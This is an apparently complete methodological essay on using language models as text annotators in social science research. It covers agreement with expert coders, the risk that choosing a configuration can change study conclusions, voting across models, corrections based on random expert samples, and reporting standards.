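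A more likely explanation is that the standard deviations also include differences between interviews. This is an inference, but it fits the published numbers closely. Suppose that 7 of Qwen's 96 answers had no matches, 26 had one, 52 had two and 11 had three. Scoring each answer separately then gives a mean F1 of 56.60 with a standard deviation of 25.65, and a mean Jaccard similarity of 43.96 with a standard deviation of 26.14. All four figures agree with the published ones to two decimal places. The same calculation reproduces Llama's four figures if 8 answers had no matches, 37 had one, 40 had two and 11 had three.

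A standard deviation calculated this way can be large even if the prompt has no effect. A model that found no values in 10% of interviews, one in 40%, two in 40% and all three in 10% would have a standard deviation of about 27 points, even if it gave identical answers under every configuration. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance into a part from differences in difficulty between items and a part from different answers to the same item. Only the second part can show how sensitive a model is to its configuration.

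The accuracy scores therefore do not show that the models were more variable than the experts. The alphas are better evidence, and they suggest that the two best models were less variable. But with only 12 interviews, the gap between 0.55 and 0.39 could be partly chance, and consistency across several prompts to one model is easier to achieve than agreement among several independent people.

### Did they vary on the same values?

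To find out whether the models were uncertain about the same values as the experts, Kostina and colleagues correlated the two sets of standard deviations across the ten values. They used Spearman's rho, which compares rankings and equals 1 if the order is identical. They also used cosine similarity to compare how often the models and the experts chose each value.

| | Rho, uncertainty | Cosine, average choices |
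|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.457 (0.345–0.579) | 0.833 |
| Mistral | 0.379 (0.220–0.532) | 0.817 |
| Llama | 0.328 (0.257–0.400) | 0.795 |
| DeepSeek | 0.309 (0.135–0.469) | 0.552 |

DeepSeek shows why the amount of uncertainty and its location need separate tests. The model's median spread was almost the same as the experts' (0.254 against 0.252), but its choices and pattern of uncertainty were the least like theirs.

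The correlations for the other models look moderately encouraging, but part of each may come from values that were irrelevant to the interview. If an interview contains nothing about hedonism, neither the experts nor the model will choose it, and its standard deviation will be zero for both. If five of the ten values were irrelevant in this way, and the model's uncertainty about the other five ranked them in exactly the opposite order to the experts', rho would still be 0.72. The observed correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 therefore do not establish that the models and the experts were uncertain about the same relevant values.

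A researcher could check this by comparing the model's uncertainty about each interview with the experts' uncertainty about a different one. If the correlation hardly falls, it reflects which values commonly come up across the interviews. A clear fall would be evidence that the model responds to ambiguity in each interview.

The cosine similarities also need a baseline. Suppose six experts choose among ten values, giving two values five votes each, a third four votes, two others two votes each, and the remaining five none. A model that chose all ten values equally often would score 0.66. Scores around 0.8 are better than that, but less impressive than they would be if an uninformative model scored zero.

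### Too much Security

All four models chose Security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may offer a complementary reading of the interviews, but also that training may have biased the models towards Security.

Schwartz's theory suggests how such a bias could arise. Schwartz (2022) describes security as a value that helps people cope with anxiety about an uncertain world and serves both their own interests and other people's. The interviewees talked about their anxieties, families and money, so a model could find something related to security in almost any transcript. But the theory concerns the relative importance of values. Someone may worry about money for an hour because they want to start a business, in which case achievement or self-direction could matter more to them than security.

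The individual expert labels could help separate the two explanations. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, at least one of two people chose the models' label for 95% of the texts, but both chose it for only 61%. The same count for Security would show how often at least one of the six experts agreed with a model that chose it. Frequent agreement would suggest that the models overstate a reading that some experts share. If no expert chose Security in most of the interviews where a model did, bias would be the better explanation.

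A fixed preference for Security would also raise a model's reliability, so a study should report reliability for each value separately and check whether the model's answer on Security changes from one interview to another.

### Combining the models

Kostina and colleagues also combined the answers of every group of three models, with all three using the same configuration, and compared three rules for doing so. Majority vote favours the values that most models chose. Borda count gives each value points according to its rank and adds them up across the models. Kemeny–Young finds the ranking that conflicts least with the individual rankings.

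| Rule | Gain in F1 | Gain in Jaccard | Gain in RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Borda count | 9.5 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| Kemeny–Young | 8.2 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

The gains of 8 to 10 points in F1 are relative to the average single model, and DeepSeek lowers that average. The four models' mean F1 is 46.0, so a gain of 9.5 brings the combined answers to about 55.5, slightly below Qwen's 56.6 on its own. Three of the four groups included DeepSeek, and part of the benefit probably came from outvoting it. Combining did improve the ranking, where Borda count reached an RBO of about 40.7, compared with 37.1 for Qwen alone.

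Combining the models' answers is still useful to someone who does not know which model is best. A researcher with expert labels for some of the interviews should compare the combined answer with that of the best single model, and use other interviews for the final test.

### How to improve the design

The most serious limit is that there were only twelve interviews. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the basic percentile bootstrap gives overly optimistic results for samples below 50, so the intervals above may be too narrow if Kostina and colleagues used it. Even if the intervals are right, detecting a difference as small as the one between Qwen's spread and the experts' (0.202 against 0.252) would take about 60 interviews. Comparing the model and the experts interview by interview could reduce this number.

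Compressing the models, which means storing their internal numbers with fewer digits to save memory, may have affected the comparison between whole interviews and segments. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that the loss of accuracy grows with the length of the input and is largest with 4-bit compression. Compression may therefore have reduced accuracy more on whole interviews than on 5,000-token segments. Running the uncompressed models on some of the interviews would show whether this matters.

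The merging prompt is another confounder, because only the segmented answers went through it. A better design would have the model score all ten values in every segment, then combine the scores twice, once with the merging prompt and once with a fixed rule. If the two methods gave different answers, the merging step would be part of the reason the segmented results differed from the unsegmented ones.

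The four prompts also changed the task. The bottom-up prompt asked for judgements about 58 subvalues, while the others contained different information, so the alphas do not measure sensitivity to wording alone. Messing requires prompt variants to share the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The study could meet this requirement with several equivalent versions of each prompt. Differences among versions of the baseline would then show the effect of wording, and differences between the baseline and PEP would show the effect of the added content.

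Finally, without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between prompts would have occurred even if the prompt had stayed the same. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.7 for its 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which is high enough to change borderline answers. If Kostina and colleagues used similar settings, the models' alphas understate how consistent their answers would be across prompts if sampling noise were averaged out.

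Repeated runs would also make it easier to compare two configurations. In Wang's example, a coding test with 164 problems, the standard error of the difference between two models was 6 points. Comparing their answers problem by problem and averaging repeated runs reduced that error to 1 or 2 points.

A crossed design with two of the prompts, three versions of each, two segmentations and three runs would give 36 answers per interview from each model. For 60 interviews, each model would produce 2,160 answers and process about 54 million tokens of transcript. The experts' time is the harder constraint. The original study needed 72 expert readings, and having all six experts read all 60 interviews would require 360. Alpha can be calculated with missing data, so the researcher could assign three of the six experts to each interview and halve the number to 180.

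## Choosing, combining and reporting configurations

A crossed design produces a set of labels for every configuration, but most projects need one label per text. A reasonable way to choose is to score each configuration against expert labels and keep the best. The winner's score will usually overstate its true performance, because it probably came first partly by luck.

Suppose a researcher tests 20 configurations on the same 100 texts, and each would match the experts on 80% of texts in the long run. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the configurations made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. In practice they share many errors, which narrows the spread, but with a correlation of 0.5 the best would still score about 85%. Its expected score on new texts would be 80%.

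Researchers should split the expert-labelled texts before testing any configuration. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, recommend three parts. The researcher takes examples for the prompt from the first, compares configurations on the second, and scores the final choice once on the third. If the researcher changes the prompt again because the final score is disappointing, the third part has been used for selection, and the final test needs new texts. All segments of a document should go into the same part, so that the final test doesn't include documents already used in the first two.

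A score of 80% on 200 test texts has a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way. Samples of this size cannot reliably separate configurations that differ by two or three points, so it makes sense to choose the cheapest of those with similar scores.

A study with only 12 interviews has too few to split. The researcher can instead choose a configuration on 11 interviews, score it on the twelfth, and repeat this until each interview has been used once for testing. The average score shows how well the method of choosing works. If the chosen configuration changes from round to round, there is too little data to identify the best one.

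Choosing a configuration by the study's result is worse than choosing it by accuracy. Suppose two parties attack their opponents equally often, and each configuration has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. With 20 independent configurations, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. A researcher who tries them all and reports only that one could publish a difference that does not exist. Testing the chosen configuration's accuracy on new texts would not reveal the problem, since it may be as accurate as the others.

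### How often the configuration changes the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of configuration, whether or not the researcher intended it.

The researchers collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and news articles. Research assistants, domain experts or crowd workers supplied most of the reference labels. Eighteen models, all now superseded, labelled the texts at temperature zero, using five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then divided each dataset into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and tested whether a label was more common in one group. They did this for 2,361 hypotheses, once with the reference labels and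 once with each configuration's labels. The table shows the error rates of the best and worst models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the reference labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that the reference labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall error rate | 31% | 50% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the reference labels. Random labeling would produce a rate of 53%, so the small Llama model was hardly better than chance.

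These figures apply to a researcher who picks a configuration without looking at the result. A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually find a configuration that gave it. At least one configuration showed a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where there was none, and a significant difference in the opposite direction for 68% of the real differences. Limiting the choice to the seven strongest models lowered the 94% only to 70%.

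High accuracy does not rule this out. In one task, a configuration with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* explains that a model with 95% accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to the variables in the study. For example, suppose two parties each give 1,000 speeches and attack their opponents in 20% of them. The model misses 50 sarcastic attacks by one party and labels 50 blunt but harmless speeches by the other as attacks. It is 95% accurate for both parties, but its labels put the attack rate at 15% for one and 25% for the other, a difference far too large to be sampling error.

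The 31% needs some qualification. When a difference falls just short of significance with human labels, changing a few labels can make it significant, and the models' labels did so in close to 70% of such cases. A second team of human coders would also have reversed some conclusions, but the study did not include one, so it can't show how much worse it is to replace the original labels with a model's than with other people's.

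Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. Wording may still matter. Their statistical model explained only 15% of the total variation. It held accuracy constant and compared prompts with and without examples, and detailed prompts with brief ones, but it did not measure the effect of paraphrasing.

They found no significant relationship between human agreement and the error rate either. But they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so agreement was perfect in many tasks and varied little overall. The finding does support the narrower warning that high human agreement on a task does not make a model's labels safe to use.

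### Model and prompt choices interact

McLaren and colleagues compared six open models, with 20 to 72 billion parameters, on four political science tasks:

- how far speakers in EU Council meetings approved of a proposal
- whether speeches in the European Parliament made the effects of climate change seem near or distant
- whether US newspaper articles were positive or negative about the economy
- which of eight topics a speech in the New Zealand parliament addressed.

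The reference labels came from crowd workers for the newspaper articles and from one to three coders for the other tasks. A different model did best on each task: Llama 3.1 on approval, Qwen 3 on climate distance, DeepSeek R1 on economic tone and GPT-OSS on topics.

The effect of a change to the prompt also depended on the model and the task. These are some of the largest effects:

| Change to the prompt | Model | Task | F1 before | F1 after |
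|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | DeepSeek R1 | Climate distance | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Role of expert political scientist | Llama 3.1 | Climate distance | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1 | Climate distance | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Economic tone | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Adding examples lowered the average scores of GPT-OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without them, although researchers often recommend it. The fall in Llama's score is also a reason to be cautious about generic roles. These roles made little difference on average in the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, but one model's score can fall even when the average barely changes.

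Some of these differences may be noise. McLaren and colleagues ran each configuration once, at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, and reported no confidence intervals. The climate results are especially uncertain because the later questions applied only to sentences that mentioned environmental impacts, and the last one applied to only about 45 sentences. A fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is probably too large to be due to chance, but a difference of a few hundredths could be.

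They recommend using a plain prompt without examples to choose the model, then testing examples, and trying other prompt styles only if the results are still poor. This keeps the number of tests small but can eliminate a model that would do well with examples. In their own results, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.39 on the climate task without examples and would have been dropped at the first step, but examples brought it close to Qwen 3, the best model on that task. Testing three shortlisted models with each of three prompts would reveal such a case and takes only nine configurations, or 1,800 labels for 200 short texts.

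Model size was a poor guide to performance. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had a higher average score than the 70-billion-parameter version. McLaren and colleagues discovered that these two were built on Llama models, while the sizes in between were built on Qwen 2.5. The model names in the software they used did not show this.

### Fixing the prompt in advance

A researcher can avoid selection by committing to one configuration before seeing any labels. The most defensible prompt is the experts' codebook, word for word, because the model and the experts then work from the same instructions. But the result still depends on the peculiarities of that prompt, and the researcher must keep it even if the model handles it badly.

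Committing to a rule for choosing a configuration is often better. The plan might be to compare nine named configurations on 200 texts, use the one that agrees best with the experts, and report the main result under all nine. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering such choices in advance and reporting the results from every configuration. If eight of the nine give the same answer, readers can see that the finding does not depend on a lucky choice. This does not amount to eight replications, though, because the configurations share many errors.

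### Voting

Combining several configurations avoids having to choose one. Voting across models raised alpha by 0.07 in the political science tasks. Nakamura and colleagues report no such gain for voting across prompts, which would probably help less because every vote comes from the same model. The interview study shows that a combined answer can beat the average model without beating the best one.

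Voting cannot remove errors that all the configurations share. If five configurations are each right on 80% of texts and make independent errors, the majority is right on 94%. Now suppose they all mislabel the same 15% of texts because of sarcasm, and make independent errors only on the rest. If each is still right on 80% of texts overall, the majority is right on just under 85%, and adding more configurations that share the error cannot raise it above 85%.

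Combining labels from several models can still leave many errors. In their tutoring study, He and colleagues combined labels from six models, each from a different developer, using eight methods that ranged from a simple majority vote to procedures that estimate each model's reliability. The combined labels matched the experts' consensus only 52% to 65% of the time, depending on the codebook. With the better codebooks, the choice of method made little difference.

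Voting can also distort totals. Suppose five configurations each independently have a 40% chance of labelling a borderline text positive. One configuration would label about 40 of 100 such texts positive, but the majority vote would label only about 32 positive. If researchers need only the share of positive texts, they should calculate it under each configuration and average the results. Storing the votes is useful in either case, because a split vote is a sign that a text may be ambiguous.

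### Sending disputed texts to experts

Those split votes can also show where the codebook needs revision. He and colleagues had six models label 6,595 remarks by mathematics tutors, using an early codebook with 29 types of tutoring move. They then tried several ways of using the models' disagreements to improve the codebook. Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences served as the experts, and GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the revisions. The table shows how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' consensus on 4,032 other remarks.

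| Codebook | Match with experts | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | |
| Revised by the model alone | 53.1% | None |
| Revised by the model, then checked and edited by experts | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Revised from experts' answers to the model's questions | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons for 120 disputed remarks | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
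| Revised by the experts over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours |

Asking experts to edit the model's proposals brought almost no improvement. He et al. suggest that a model's choice of which side of a boundary a difficult case belongs on is only a guess. The experts did better when they labelled the cases themselves, without seeing the models' answers, and explained their decisions. Most of the gain came from the labels on which the models had disagreed most, where the F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

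The comparison between three hours and 300 is misleading, however. The 300 hours cover the whole annotation project, and the experts drew on what they had learned in those six months when they did the three-hour exercise. They also did it last, after the other two exercises. The experiment had no comparison group in which experts explained randomly chosen remarks, so the gain may have come from the explanations and not from choosing disputed cases. The experiment covered only one project with two experts, and the method should be tested with experts who are new to the data.

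Reviewing only disputed texts misses those on which every model makes the same mistake. Nakamura and colleagues recommend coding a small random sample by hand before moving on to texts on which the models disagree. They would revise the codebook until clearer rules no longer settle the disagreements. During this process, researchers should drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, since its disagreements may only reflect its weakness. After the last revision, the experts have to label new texts for the final test, because their earlier labels followed different rules.

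### Carrying ambiguity into the result

Even a good codebook will leave some texts with more than one defensible label. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving these unresolved and calculating the range of results they allow. Suppose that of 1,000 texts, 300 are clearly positive, 550 are clearly negative and 150 are ambiguous. Counting every ambiguous text as negative gives a share of 30%, and counting every one as positive gives 45%. In general, the share $\theta$ lies between

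$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-A_i)Y_i \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-A_i)Y_i + A_i\big]$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is 1 if its label is positive and 0 if it is negative.

This range is not a confidence interval. Labelling more texts of the same kind will not narrow it, but a clearer codebook might. If the 1,000 texts are a random sample from a larger corpus, sampling error widens the range to about 27% to 48%.

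Checking every text for ambiguity would take too long in a large corpus, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a stand-in and correct it with a random sample. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of the corpus. A researcher reads 100 random texts, including 20 on which the models disagreed, and finds that 15 of the 100 are ambiguous. The estimate for the corpus falls by 5 points, from 20% to 15%. Calling a doubtful text ambiguous is safer, because missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow.

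They applied the method to 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to test whether permanent members of the Security Council are more likely to present climate change as a security issue. They read 200 random passages and judged 24 (12%) to be ambiguous. One of these called climate change a grave threat to human survival but did not mention the Security Council, which the definition seemed to require. Even with so few ambiguous passages, the resulting range included both positive and negative effects. An ordinary regression on the models' majority labels gave a much more precise estimate because it treated every label as settled.

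For comparisons between groups, these ranges can be too wide. Suppose two parties each have 30% clearly positive speeches and 15% ambiguous ones. The difference between them could range from −15 to +15 points, but the extremes require counting all of one party's ambiguous speeches as positive and all of the other's as negative, which a rule that treats both parties alike would rarely do. A researcher could report the full range alongside the results from a strict and a lenient version of the codebook, each applied to both parties.

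### Correcting the result with a random expert sample

The bounds deal with texts that have no single right label. The researcher can correct the total for ordinary errors, including those that every configuration shares, by having experts label a random subset of the texts.

Suppose a model labels 40% of 10,000 texts as positive. Experts then label 400 of the texts, chosen at random. The model had marked 164 of these as positive, but the experts mark only 132, because they reject 40 of the model's positives and add 8 that it missed. The model's share in the subset is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the corpus is 32%:

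$$\text{corrected share} = \text{model's share in the corpus} + (\text{experts' share} - \text{model's share in the subset})$$

The standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 points if the researcher used only the 400 expert labels. Using the model therefore improves precision about as much as doubling the number of expert labels would. In this example, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the expert labels alone if the model disagreed with the experts on more than about 22% of texts, with errors equally common in both directions.

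The subset must be random, or at least every text must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If experts labeled only the disputed texts, the estimate of the model's error rate would be too high. Confidence-driven inference, one of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested, selects more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, then weights the labels to compensate. It also reduces the influence of the model's labels if they are uninformative.

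Baumann and colleagues found that replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a correction, still produced a significant result for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. Correcting with confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the share of real differences missed rose by up to 60 percentage points, because a hundred labels contain limited information.

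In the same tests, using 1,000 human labels without a model gave an overall error rate of about 20%, lower on average than that of any method that used a model. This comparison favours the human labels because the datasets were small. The 1,000 texts could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, and a result based on that large a share was bound to resemble the result from the full set of human labels. That advantage would disappear in a corpus of 100,000 texts. Still, a researcher who can afford 1,000 expert labels and needs only one or two totals should first check whether a model is necessary.

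The correction pulls the result towards the experts' labels, whatever those labels are. If the experts disagree about a text, it is better to treat it as ambiguous and include it in the bounds than to let a narrow majority decide its label.

### A deployed case: mapping AI governance documents

Researchers at MIT and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used language models to map about 1,000 documents on AI governance. They compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, and report that the models tend to over-attribute, finding a topic in documents that do not really cover it.

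Six reviewers are enough to show how far people disagree about a document, but it takes more than six documents to show how a model behaves across 1,000. If a type of document makes up a tenth of the collection, more than half of random samples of six will contain no examples of it.

Over-attribution matters most for rare topics. Suppose a model finds every document that covers a topic, but also reports the topic in 10% of the documents that do not. If 50% of the documents cover it, the model reports it in 55%, a tolerable error. If only 2% do, the model reports it in about 12%, nearly six times the true share. A map with errors like these would hide the gaps in governance that readers may be looking for. Voting among the models would not help if they all over-attribute. Expert labels for 100 or 200 randomly chosen documents could show how large the error is for common topics, but rare topics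 would need a larger sample or one that includes more of the documents in which the models reported those topics.

### What a report should contain

Baumann and colleagues, McLaren and colleagues, and Nakamura and colleagues all give recommendations for reporting. Together with the problems described above, they suggest that a report should contain:

- the full codebook, with any changes made during the project, and the version that the experts and the model each received
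- the number of human annotators, their expertise and training, and whether they worked independently
- the experts' alpha, raw agreement and share of positive labels, measured before any discussion
- the exact name, version and size of each model, the date of use, and any compression
- the complete prompts, including examples and where they came from
- the segmentation, the aggregation rule and the sampling settings
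- every configuration tried, including abandoned ones, and the rule for choosing among them
- how the labelled texts were divided between choosing and testing, and the final test score with a confidence interval
- the number of missing or unusable answers, and how the analysis treated them
- agreement between repeated runs, between configurations, and between the model and individual experts
- whether the model's labels varied on the same texts as the experts'
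- the main result under every planned configuration, with effect sizes as well as significance
- the range that ambiguous texts allow, and any correction based on a random expert sample
- running time and cost, and energy use if the model ran locally
- the individual labels from people and models, with the analysis code, as far as privacy and copyright allow.
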